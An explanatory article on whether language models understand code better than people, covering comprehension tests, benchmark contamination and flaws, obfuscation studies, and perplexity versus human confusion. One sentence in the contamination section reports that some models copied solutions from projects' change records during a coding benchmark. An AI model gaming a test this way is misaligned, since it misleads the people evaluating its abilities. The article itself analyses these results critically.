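# Do language models understand code better than people, and could they build their successors?

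## What does it mean to understand code, and how is it tested?

Program comprehension means working out what code does, how it does it and what it is for. Programmers need it whenever they repair, extend or review somebody else's software. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) cites estimates that it takes 30 to 70% of a programmer's working time. Since about 2022 language models have been doing the same work, and researchers have begun to compare them with human programmers. The comparison matters for everyday software. It also bears on whether a model could build its successor, the next and more capable model that a developer trains, because software is a large part of what goes into a model.

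A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, including code, and is then trained further to follow instructions. Many models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. This makes a large difference with code. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) on predicting what programs will do, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 74.8% of questions correctly with high reasoning and 25.2% at the minimum setting. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run programs and correct its own work. Without tools, a model has to predict what a program will do from the text alone.

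### The Block Model

Researchers have no agreed definition of what it means to understand code. Wyrich and colleagues reviewed 95 experiments on human readers, published between 1979 and 2019, and concluded that how a study measures comprehension often becomes its definition by default. *Fostering Program Comprehension in Novice Programmers* (Izu, Schulte and colleagues, 2019) describes comprehension as building a mental model of a program's parts, its behaviour when it runs, and its purpose. Nobody can observe a mental model directly, in a person or in a machine, so experimenters set a task and measure the result. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination of task and measurement a proxy.

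*Block Model* (Schulte, 2008), which comes from teaching, sets out what there is to understand in a program. It divides a program into four levels: atoms, which are single statements or smaller elements; blocks, which are groups of statements that do one job, such as a loop; the relations between blocks; and the macrostructure, which is the program as a whole. A reader can look at each level as text, as something that runs, and as something with a purpose. This gives twelve aspects of a program to understand, and a reader can be strong in one and weak in another.

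A small Python function, adapted from an exercise that Izu and colleagues reprint, shows the cells at work:

```python
def count_evens(n):
    """Count the even numbers from 1 to n."""
    count = 0
    for i in range(n):
        if i % 2 == 0:
            count += 1
    return count
```

The line in triple quotation marks is a comment for human readers. In Python, `range(n)` produces the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, and `i % 2` is the remainder when i is divided by 2.

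| Level | As text | When it runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom | `count += 1` is an assignment | Adds one to `count` | Records one more even number |
| Block | The loop and its indented lines | Checks 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 | Finds the even numbers in a range |
| Relations | The loop uses `n`; the last line uses `count` | `n` fixes where the loop stops | The loop supplies the answer that the function returns |
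| Macrostructure | One function, one input, one result | Counts even numbers from 0 to n − 1 | Should count even numbers from 1 to n |

The bottom row contains a fault. With n = 4, the loop finds 0 and 2, so the function returns 2, which happens to be the right count for 2 and 4. With n = 5, the loop finds 0, 2 and 4, so the function returns 3, although only two even numbers lie between 1 and 5. The function is right for every even n and one too high for every odd n. Without the comment, this would be a correct count that starts from zero, because, as Izu and colleagues point out, a program's purpose comes from outside the program.

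### Five tests and what they miss

Output prediction is the easiest test to grade. The reader sees the function and an input, say n = 5, and must state the exact result without running anything. Macke and Doyle (2024), in *Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding*, defend it as a stand-in for understanding because nobody truly understands software without being able to predict its behaviour. The standard version for models is *CRUXEval* (2024), a set of 800 Python functions, each with one input; a computer checks every answer by running the code. A reader can pass by tracing the function line by line and answering 3, without noticing that the function is meant to count even numbers or that 3 is the wrong count. A reader who recognises "count the evens" and skips the tracing can also pass, because the guess for n = 4 would be 2, which happens to be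 right. Izu and colleagues describe this habit in students, who spot a familiar pattern and may not check whether the loop begins at 0 or 1. A model trained on thousands of similar loops can take the same shortcut, and whether the test catches it depends on the input.

Asking a model to explain the code's purpose in words tests the kind of understanding in the right-hand column of the table. But a model can pass by repeating the comment, which describes what the programmer wanted and may not match what the code does. To measure how much comments can mislead models, Macke and Doyle had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write tests for 164 short functions, then do so again with a comment from a different function attached to each. The share of correct tests fell from 44.7% to 22.1% for GPT-3.5 and from 78.5% to 68.1% for GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old.

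To find the fault, a reader has to compare what the code does with what it should do. But a reader who distrusts every loop boundary will flag this one from habit, along with correct ones. A fair test therefore includes correct functions and counts how often the reader flags them.

Judging equivalence means deciding whether another version behaves the same. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Understanding program comprehension using the Block Model* (2023) lists this among its exercises about a program's purpose. For example, the single line `return (n + 1) // 2`, where `//` divides and rounds down, gives the same result as the loop for every n from zero upwards, fault included. But for n = −2, the loop never starts and the function returns 0, while the single line returns −1. A few sample inputs could miss this difference. And because equivalence is a yes-or-no question, someone who guesses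 is right half the time.

The last test is to change the code safely. Replacing `range(n)` with `range(1, n + 1)` repairs the function but may break another part of the program. For example, if that part calls `count_evens(5)` to count the even positions in a five-item list numbered from 0, it needs the old answer, 3. Benchmarks built from real projects try to test both the fix and its side effects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a model is given a bug report and the project's code but not the tests. Some of those tests fail until the bug is fixed, and others check that the rest of the code still works.

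Such grading is only as reliable as the tests. The faulty function would pass checks at n = 4 and n = 10 without being repaired. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit posted on the forum LessWrong, found flawed tests in a benchmark of real repairs. One task was to let users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. In another project, the tests required the operator "is not one of" to behave like "is one of", so a correct solution failed.

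Success on one kind of test is poor evidence of success on another. Su and McMillan (2025), in *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, found that models of the GPT-4o generation wrote and summarised code well but did badly at mapping which functions call which and where data flows. Training can also improve one skill without improving another. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reports that Meta trained a small model on step-by-step records of running Python programs, and its CRUXEval output-prediction score rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its success rate at repairing real projects went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

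Arvan and colleagues checked how well the usual tests of code understanding work on people. Five senior engineers agreed on a ranking of eight pieces of code by difficulty, and 44 students then did the tests on the same code. The time students took to answer questions about inputs and outputs matched the engineers' ranking best. Ratings and written summaries matched it weakly, and results on syntax questions, such as how many loops there are, had almost no correlation with it or a negative one. These correlations are rough because there were only eight pieces of code. Answer time, the best of these measures, is also hard to use for a model, because a model's speed depends on its hardware.

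### Better than which people?

A claim that models beat people needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same task under specified conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model, and sampling adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample may suit tests of general reasoning, but most people in it could not program, so beating them on code tasks would prove little.

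In practice the people tested are usually students. Arvan and colleagues put the share of comprehension studies with student participants at about 90%, and doubt that the results carry over to professionals. Eye-tracking studies support that doubt, because novices tend to read code from top to bottom while experts jump to the parts that matter. Labels can hide this difference. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compares models with human results that include a row for "experts", but all 50 participants were undergraduates, who reported their own programming experience.

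The time allowed also affects a human baseline, since the same engineer may perform differently with two minutes than with two days. Reports often omit it. In a related field, *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of the 49 stated a time limit.

A programmer or an agent that can run code can call `count_evens(5)` and see the answer, 3. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Codoku* that output prediction stops measuring reasoning once a model has tools. Their alternative is a puzzle made from a program with missing pieces, which will not run until the solver fills them in. Comparing an agent that has tools with a student working on paper mostly measures the effect of the tools.

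### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items. OpenAI compares it to showing students the exam questions beforehand. The company checked for it in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from public projects, by having GPT-5 question three other models over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details that could only have come from their training data. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the task description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced such details when given only the task's identifier. Answers can also leak during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

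A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate good models from better ones. Tests with easy items saturate sooner. CRUXEval includes only functions of 3 to 13 lines that an undergraduate-level programmer could solve mentally, according to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so a perfect score on it is little evidence that a model understands harder code. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026) found that two older models became much less reliable on structurally complex functions, a drop that a total score hides when most of the functions are simple.

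As scores near the top of a benchmark, faults in the test start to account for most of the remaining failures. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. The company recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because many of those tasks are broken too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates the share at about 30%. Some broken tasks are too easy to pass and others are nearly impossible, so 80% may already be about the highest score a model can reach honestly.

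### From GPT-3 to coding agents

In July 2022 the programmer Simon Willison described a new use for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT, in *Using GPT-3 to explain how code works* (Willison, 2022). He pasted in a dense piece of Python, and GPT-3 explained it clearly. With one further question, he also understood a piece of JavaScript that he had been unable to follow. But when he asked which of two database queries was more efficient and why, GPT-3 chose one and gave a reason that sounded convincing but that he judged very misleading. The question was partly to blame, because it left little room for the answer that the choice made no difference.

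Two tests of how well models handle code soon appeared: SWE-bench in 2023, which uses real bugs from 12 Python projects, and CRUXEval in January 2024. Su and McMillan note that by November 2024 Google estimated that AI wrote more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed. By 2026 tests usually evaluated an agent working in a whole codebase with a command line, compilers and debuggers.

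Agents now also help check the tests. In OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, agents ran each suspect project's tests, read the surrounding code and studied how earlier attempts had failed. A researcher then made the final judgment. Five experienced engineers reviewed each suspect task separately. The agent-assisted review marked 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and the engineers marked 249.

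## Can models work out what a program will do as well as people can?

In a test on short functions, a small reasoning model from January 2025 predicted outputs more accurately than computer science undergraduates did. Current models do well on short runs of much harder programs, but they still make many mistakes when a program runs for a long time or when they have to give intermediate values. No people took the benchmark behind these newer results, so it cannot show how a professional programmer would compare.

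### Students and small models on the same functions

The direct comparison comes from two studies at the University of Texas at Dallas. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) gave 50 undergraduates short Python and JavaScript functions, each with an input, and asked for the exact output. The students had 75 minutes to answer 12 questions and could work on paper, but could not run code, look anything up or use AI. The questions came from 20 functions, ten in each language, all under 15 lines long in their original form. Le and colleagues then gave the same questions to seven language models.

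Both groups saw some functions in their original form and others obfuscated, meaning rewritten to be hard to read without changing what they do. Obfuscation removes clues such as helpful names and familiar layouts, so the reader has to work from the logic.

Plain renaming replaces meaningful names with meaningless ones. The even-counting function from the previous section would become:

```python
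def myFunct(var_3f):
    var_a1 = 0
    for var_9c in range(var_3f):
        if var_9c % 2 == 0:
            var_a1 += 1
    return var_a1
```

Misleading renaming uses real words that suggest the wrong purpose. In the student study, a function that computes a number sequence got the name `smoothArea`, and its input `n` became `_lastNSecs`.

Control-flow flattening leaves the names alone and hides the order of the steps. In Python, it cuts the function into pieces and puts them in a loop, where a counter decides which piece runs next:

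```python
def count_evens(n):
    s = 0
    while s < 3:
        if s == 0:
            count = 0
            s = 1
        elif s == 1:
            for i in range(n):
                if i % 2 == 0:
                    count += 1
            s = 2
        else:
            return count
```

The JavaScript version hides simple operations. For example, `x == y` becomes a call to a function stored elsewhere under a meaningless name. The hardest level combines flattening with plain renaming.

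The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the students and the two best models. "Experienced students" are those who reported a year or more of experience.

| Version of the code | All students | Experienced students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5 | 40.5 | 63.8 | 45.0 |
| Plain renaming | 38.7 | 44.0 | 64.2 | 44.0 |
| Misleading renaming | 38.0 | 55.6 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
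| Flattening | 34.1 | 40.0 | 57.0 | 37.6 |
| Flattening and renaming | 31.1 | 37.5 | 56.2 | 33.0 |

The best model beat the students as a whole at every level. The other five scored between 3% and 23%, below the students at every level. The four reasoning models tended to fail on the same questions as the students (rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.47), but the three without a reasoning mode did not.

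The two best models did worse with misleading names than with meaningless ones. The DeepSeek model's score was 12 points lower and SmolLM3's was 10 points lower, while the students' score was less than one point lower. Most of the DeepSeek model's drop was in JavaScript, where its score fell from 58% to 38%. In Python it fell from 70% to 65%.

The experienced students, by contrast, did best with misleading names. Le and colleagues call this group experts and conclude that experts rely more on a program's structure than on its names. But judging from the published percentages, the 55.6% rests on only 27 answers, with 4 of 11 right in JavaScript and 11 of 16 in Python. With four fewer correct answers, the group would have scored 41%, about the same as on the original code. The 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 27 is roughly 37% to 72%. This is too little evidence to conclude that misleading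 names help experienced readers, or even that they do no harm.

The comparison is also weak evidence about current models. The seven models came out between July 2023 and July 2025 and have at most 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Their scores are averages over 21 prompts, which lowers them because some prompts told the model not to think and one limited it to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). Scores can depend heavily on the prompt. On the original code, Phi-4-mini scored 0% with a plain request and 65% with a worked example and an instruction to simulate the code line by line. With the plain request, the DeepSeek model scored 70% on the original code and 60% on the hardest level, but each of these figures covers only 20 questions.

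The human baseline is weak too. The test mixed Python and JavaScript questions, although 14 of the 50 students had never used Python and 16 had never used JavaScript. Lack of effort also played a part. One function computes a sequence that starts with 0, 0 and 1, and each later number is the sum of the previous three. Students had to give the value at position 14, which is 927 and takes twelve additions to reach. Of the twelve students who saw this function in its original form or with misleading names, one got it right, and most of the others gave small numbers such as 3, 5 or 12. Any undergraduate can do twelve additions on paper, so most of these students were probably guessing.

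The students' averages also combine very different results for JavaScript and Python. With plain renaming, their score fell from 43% to 21% in JavaScript but rose from 38% to 53% in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that meaningful names led readers of the Python code to guess quickly. Each percentage is based on only 47 to 67 answers, and different students answered each version, so chance may explain part of the difference.

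### Long runs and intermediate values

Tests on short functions no longer distinguish between the better models. When *CRUXEval* introduced such a test in January 2024, the best model, GPT-4, correctly predicted 63% of the functions' outputs. By September 2025, Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model reached 94.3%.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, the October 2026 benchmark, uses longer programs and longer runs. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard contest problems. Each case has four questions. In two, the model must give the program's final output, once for an input that leads to a short run and once for an input that leads to a long one. In the other two, it must give the values of certain variables during the long run, first at a set point inside a loop and then just after the loop ends. The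 models had no tools, so they could not run the code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
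| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With reasoning on, the four models score similarly on short runs but very differently on intermediate values. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Sol gets only about a tenth of the intermediate values right, and the other two models get almost none. A model that has to answer immediately can't write down the program's state as it changes.

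The same model often gets a program right on a short run but wrong on a long one. For the Python programs, the benchmark has 1,372 pairs of answers from the four high-reasoning settings, each covering a short and a long run of the same program. The model was right only on the short run in 339 pairs, and right only on the long run in 26. Length may not be the only cause, because a longer input can also lead the program through different branches and produce larger numbers. The number of separate paths through the code had no consistent link with errors. Formatting may explain some of the lost marks, since about a quarter of the answers from GLM-5.3 and from Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning on did not follow the required layout.

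The models did worst on a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The routine finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network, and the benchmark ran it on 30 networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly and got none of the intermediate values right. The other six settings produced no correct answers. Five more answers would have passed if the grader had ignored extra spaces and line breaks at the ends. Results from one routine are weak evidence about library code in general.

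These scores have no human baseline, so the only available comparison is the student study, which used different questions. GPT-5.6 Sol gets 93% of short runs right on programs that are mostly harder than the ones on which students scored 40%, so it would almost certainly beat those students on their own test. It is unclear how it compares with professionals, especially if they had hours rather than minutes for each program. A human baseline for the long runs would be hard to collect because few people would willingly trace a thousand steps by hand.

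### Tracing and insight

A reader can predict a program's output by tracing the run step by step, or by noticing something about the program that makes most of the steps unnecessary. One of the benchmark's contest programs, abc310_e, allows both.

The program takes a string of zeros and ones, `S`. It looks at every unbroken stretch of the string and combines the digits of each stretch from left to right with an operation called NAND, which gives 0 if both digits are 1 and otherwise gives 1. It then counts the stretches that end up as 1. The main loop, shortened here and with clearer names, does all of this in one pass:

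```python
zeros, ones, total = 0, 0, 0
for digit in S:
    if digit == '1':
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    else:
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    total += ones
print(total)
```

After each digit, `zeros` and `ones` hold the number of stretches ending at that digit that come to 0 and to 1. The program adds the new value of `ones` to the running total, `total`. For the short input, "00110", a full trace takes five steps:

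| Digit | `zeros` | `ones` | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The output is 9. The long input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the same method takes 1,002 steps. But the first few pairs of digits already show a pattern:

| Pair | `zeros`, `ones` after "0" | `zeros`, `ones` after "1" | Added to `total` | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
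| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 12 |

Pair k seems to add 2k to the total and leave the counters at 2k − 2 and 2. The code shows that this pattern must continue. From those values, the next "0" sets `ones` to the sum of the counters, 2k, and adds that to the total. The next "1" sets the counters to 2k and 2 and adds 2. Pair k + 1 therefore adds 2k + 2, which fits the pattern. After 501 pairs, the total is 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 501) = 501 × 502 = 251,502.

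The same shortcut gives the intermediate values. The checkpoint inside the loop comes after 501 digits, which is 250 complete pairs and one more "0". The pairs contribute 250 × 251 = 62,750, and the extra "0" adds 500, for a total of 63,250. A reader who knows the formula but miscounts the digits by one will get the wrong total.

A correct answer does not show whether a model worked through all 1,002 steps, found the formula, or recognised a contest problem from its training data. A small pilot in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* tested whether models lack insight. GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions about long runs of 12 difficult programs, three times each, with and without a hint. The hint was a correct rule about the program, similar to "pair k adds 2k". When the model gave only the output, the hint raised its score from 24 to 26 out of 36. When it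 explained its reasoning first, it scored 24 with or without the hint. Some answers repeated the rule correctly but then made a mistake in the arithmetic or in copying a value. A lack of insight therefore does not seem to have been the main problem for these programs, though 12 programs are too few to settle it.

Other tests depend less on forward tracing. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of the statements a program had executed and asked for an input that would make it take exactly that path. This requires working backwards from the outcome of every branch. The paths averaged 233 statements, 103 of which were branches or loop conditions. The leading models found a correct input for more than 65% of the paths.

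Models can also go wrong when a language's rules differ from the usual ones. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues gave open models the complete rules of a small programming language and asked whether a program would run or stop with an error. One version of the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction and `*` meant division. In that version, `6 * (x + 3)` divides by zero when x is 3. The models did especially badly on this version because they tended to read the symbols in the usual way. They also did worse on longer programs.

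### Does tracing matter when an agent can run the code?

A coding agent can run abc310_e instead of tracing it, and see the output, 251,502, in a moment. It can also run the program on one, two, three and four repeats of "01", get 2, 6, 12 and 20, and guess the formula. But test runs cannot show that the formula holds for every length. Showing that requires an argument from the code, like the one above, or a machine-checked proof.

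Models often write correct programs whose output they cannot reliably predict. *ReMind* (Gao, Peng and Ren, 2025) tested four models that are now old: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's o1 at two levels of reasoning effort. It kept only problems where every model had written a program that passed all the tests. Each model then had to predict its own program's output on up to 15 test inputs, and got credit for a program only if every prediction was right. On 152 short exercises, scores ranged from 55.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 97.4% for o1 at high effort. On 328 contest problems, the best score was 64.0%.

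This scoring makes the gap look larger than it is. The contest programs had about 15 test inputs each, so a model that got 97% of its individual predictions right would get every input for a program right only about 64% of the time, if its errors were random. Still, some of the weakness was real and depended on which model had written the code. On the short exercises, DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5% on its own programs and between 49% and 55% on the other models' programs, which did the same job.

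A model that gets better at tracing code does not necessarily get better at fixing bugs. As the previous section noted, training on records of running programs greatly improved a small Meta model's output prediction but not its bug-fixing. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) then added records of agents editing files, running commands and reading the results in real projects. The share of bugs fixed rose from 18.4% to 22.1%, while output prediction stayed about the same. These were small models at an early stage of training, and a test of 500 bugs can easily miss a gain of a point or two. Still, the result makes sense, because an agent that can run the project's tests has less need to predict what the code will do, and much of its work is finding the right file and deciding what to change.

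Tracing helps more when a model uses it to check its own work. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained models to describe a program's run step by step in ordinary language, then rewarded them for predicting outputs correctly. Training of this kind raised the accuracy with which Meta's model predicted the outputs of contest solutions from 57.7% to 80.2% on one set of problems and from 68.6% to 86.5% on another. The researchers then had models write several solutions to a problem, predict how each would do on the examples in the problem statement, and submit the one they predicted would pass the most. This raised the share of problems solved by up to 5.5 percentage points.

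Running the solutions worked slightly better than predicting their outputs, so an agent that can run its code quickly should do so. But a program may be unfinished or depend on software that is not installed. Running it can also be slow. Maimon and colleagues point to MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering in which a run can take up to nine hours. Work on a successor involves many slow experiments like these, and good predictions could let a developer skip the least promising ones. But a model cannot trace hours of training line by line, so it would have to predict the result without following every step, as one can with the formula for abc310_e.

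## Is the code that confuses people the code that confuses models?

Some of the code that confuses people also confuses models, but the overlap seems to shrink as models improve. Notation that surprises programmers is also hard for language models to predict, but recent models usually get the right answer anyway. Standard measures of a program's complexity are a weak guide to where either models or people fail.

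If models failed where people fail, reviewers checking a model's work could concentrate on the code that looks hard. But if models fail elsewhere, some of their mistakes will be in code that looks too simple to check, and a high benchmark score won't reveal them.

### Brain activity and perplexity

Some short patterns regularly mislead programmers even though the code is correct. Researchers call them atoms of confusion. They are common in real software: van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, cite a survey of 14 large C and C++ projects that found one every 23 lines on average. This Java example changes a variable in the middle of a calculation:

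```java
int R = 3 + V1++;
```

The plain version takes two steps:

```java
int R = 3 + V1;
V1++;
```

If `V1` is 5, both versions set `R` to 8 and then raise `V1` to 6. A reader who raises `V1` first gets 9.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, used 72 such pairs to compare people's brain activity with a model's perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model. As a model reads, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, and one with a probability of 1/500 has a perplexity of 500. For a sequence of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

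perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4, the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8. In one pair, the highest perplexity in the part that differs was 1 in the plain version and 555 in the confusing one.

The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 24 programmers each worked out the output of 72 snippets while electrodes recorded their brain activity and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Abdelsalam and colleagues used the signal at the front of the head 0.4 to 0.8 seconds after a programmer looked at the critical part of a snippet. In ordinary reading, this signal rises when a sentence ends in an unexpected but plausible way.

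In the confusing versions, snippets with higher perplexity tended to have a stronger brain response. The rank correlation was 0.47, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. In the plain versions the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The data are noisy because each snippet's brain response is an average of at most 12 readings.

The researchers also used peaks in perplexity to search for confusing code automatically. The search found 46 of the 72 known confusing patterns, but it also flagged 27 of their 72 plain counterparts. Saarland University's *Humans and large language models respond surprisingly similarly to confusing program code* (2025) reports that the method also found more than 150 new patterns that coincided with increased brain activity. The evidence for those is weak, because when the researchers analysed the new regions separately, the correlations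 with brain activity were 0.36 in confusing snippets and 0.24 in plain ones, and both confidence intervals included zero.

The perplexity figures come from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, and five smaller models gave very similar results. Much larger models may match people less well. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) describes research on ordinary prose in which larger models' word-by-word surprise predicts human reading times worse than smaller models' does. One explanation is that large models become better than people at predicting rare words. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports a similar trend for brain scans. Nobody has yet shown whether this happens with code, or at what model size.

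### Does surprise lead to mistakes?

Perplexity measures how unexpected code is to a model, not whether the model gets it wrong. A model can have high perplexity on `3 + V1++` and still calculate 8, just as a person can pause at it and then get it right. The correlation of 0.47 is between the model's perplexity and the programmers' surprise, and it doesn't use any answers from either.

Van de Wetering and colleagues tested for mistakes directly by asking GPT-5.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3.5 to predict the output of code from three widely used C++ libraries, with and without a confusing pattern. Three patterns known to confuse people did not reduce any model's accuracy: the kind of increment shown above, calculations that depend on the order of operators, and the rarely used comma operator.

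Octal numbers caused the clearest drop in scores. In C++, a leading zero marks a number as octal, or base 8, so `013` means 1 × 8 + 3 = 11. GPT-5.3's score fell from five out of five to two, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from five to four. The models read the octal numbers as ordinary decimals, as a person who had missed the zero would. They made the same mistake when explaining code in words, which they otherwise almost always did correctly.

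This is a pilot study with only five samples per pattern. A gap as large as five against two would appear about one time in six even if the notation made no difference, although the matching mistakes in the explanations make it less likely that the gap is due to chance. The study also had no human participants, so it shows that several patterns well known for confusing people no longer confuse these models, but not how often programmers would have misread the same code.

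### Can complexity measures predict a model's errors?

Programmers have long used formulas to estimate how hard code is to understand. One of the best known is cyclomatic complexity, which for a simple function is the number of decisions plus one. Each loop and each `if` counts as a decision. The table shows the cyclomatic complexity of programs from the previous sections, along with invented results for a model that has to predict their outputs.

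| Program | Decisions | Cyclomatic complexity | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return (n + 1) // 2` | 0 | 1 | Right |
| `count_evens`, n = 5 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| Flattened `count_evens`, n = 5 | 5 | 6 | Right |
| Main loop of `abc310_e`, 1,002 digits | 2 | 3 | Wrong |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the score ranks the right one as easier, with a tie counting as half. Comparing each of the first three programs with `abc310_e` gives three pairs. Complexity ranks the first program as easier than `abc310_e`, ties on the second and ranks the third as harder, so its AUROC is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, no better than guessing. The number of steps in the run would rank all three pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1.

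Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this on a large scale. They showed models a Python program, an input and a proposed output, and asked whether the output was correct. Half of the proposed outputs were wrong, and came from running the same program on a different input. The researchers then tried to predict which of 12,563 questions each model would get right. They used about 300 measures that don't require running the code, including the program's length, cyclomatic complexity and the shape of its structure.

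These measures predicted success poorly. The average AUROC across five models was 0.55 with all the measures and 0.63 with only the most useful ones, about 17 per model. Length was the most common of these, and longer programs were slightly harder. The researchers also trained a small neural network, UniXcoder, to predict each model's successes from the raw code, input and proposed output. It did much better, with an average AUROC of 0.86. They conclude that models' failures follow their own patterns, which human measures do not capture.

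The gap between 0.63 and 0.86 is weaker evidence than it looks, because UniXcoder could read the proposed output, while the complexity measures included only its length. Most of the language models' errors seem to have been rejections of correct outputs. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, appears to have accepted only 51% of the correct outputs while rejecting 96% of the wrong ones. (The published table labels these rates the other way round, but only this reading fits the model's accuracy of 73.8%.) A predictor based only on whether the proposed output was correct would therefore score about 0.79 for this model. UniXcoder could often tell whether an output was correct, since it was right 81.5% of the time when trained to judge outputs itself.

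A low AUROC also does not show that models differ from people, because no people took the test. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that complexity measures predict human performance badly too. So the low AUROC is at least as much evidence that these measures are poor predictors as it is evidence that models differ from people.

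Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*. They asked models to tidy up 5,000 Python contest programs without changing what the programs did, then compared the results with each program's CodeHealth, a quality score designed to reflect how hard code is for people to understand. All five mid-sized models broke fewer of the programs that scored well. The best of them, Qwen3-Coder-30B, preserved the behaviour of 80.7% of the high-scoring programs and 72.2% of the others. Two of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the score.

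Yet the two studies' numbers are close. A gap of 80.7% to 72.2% corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.56, because most programs in both groups still work afterward. Predictors that combined CodeHealth with program length and perplexity scored between 0.54 and 0.57, below the 0.63 that Mächtle and colleagues describe as minimal. Human-oriented quality makes a real difference on average, but it does little to predict which programs a model will break.

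The difference may also be shrinking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved 86.8% of the healthy programs and 84.0% of the others. As part of a coding agent, it preserved 96.2% and 94.8%. Neither gap was statistically significant, though these tests covered only 1,000 programs and could have missed a small effect. The strongest model Mächtle and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS 120B, answered 96% of their questions correctly, which leaves few errors in which to find a pattern.

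### Are models closer to professionals than to students?

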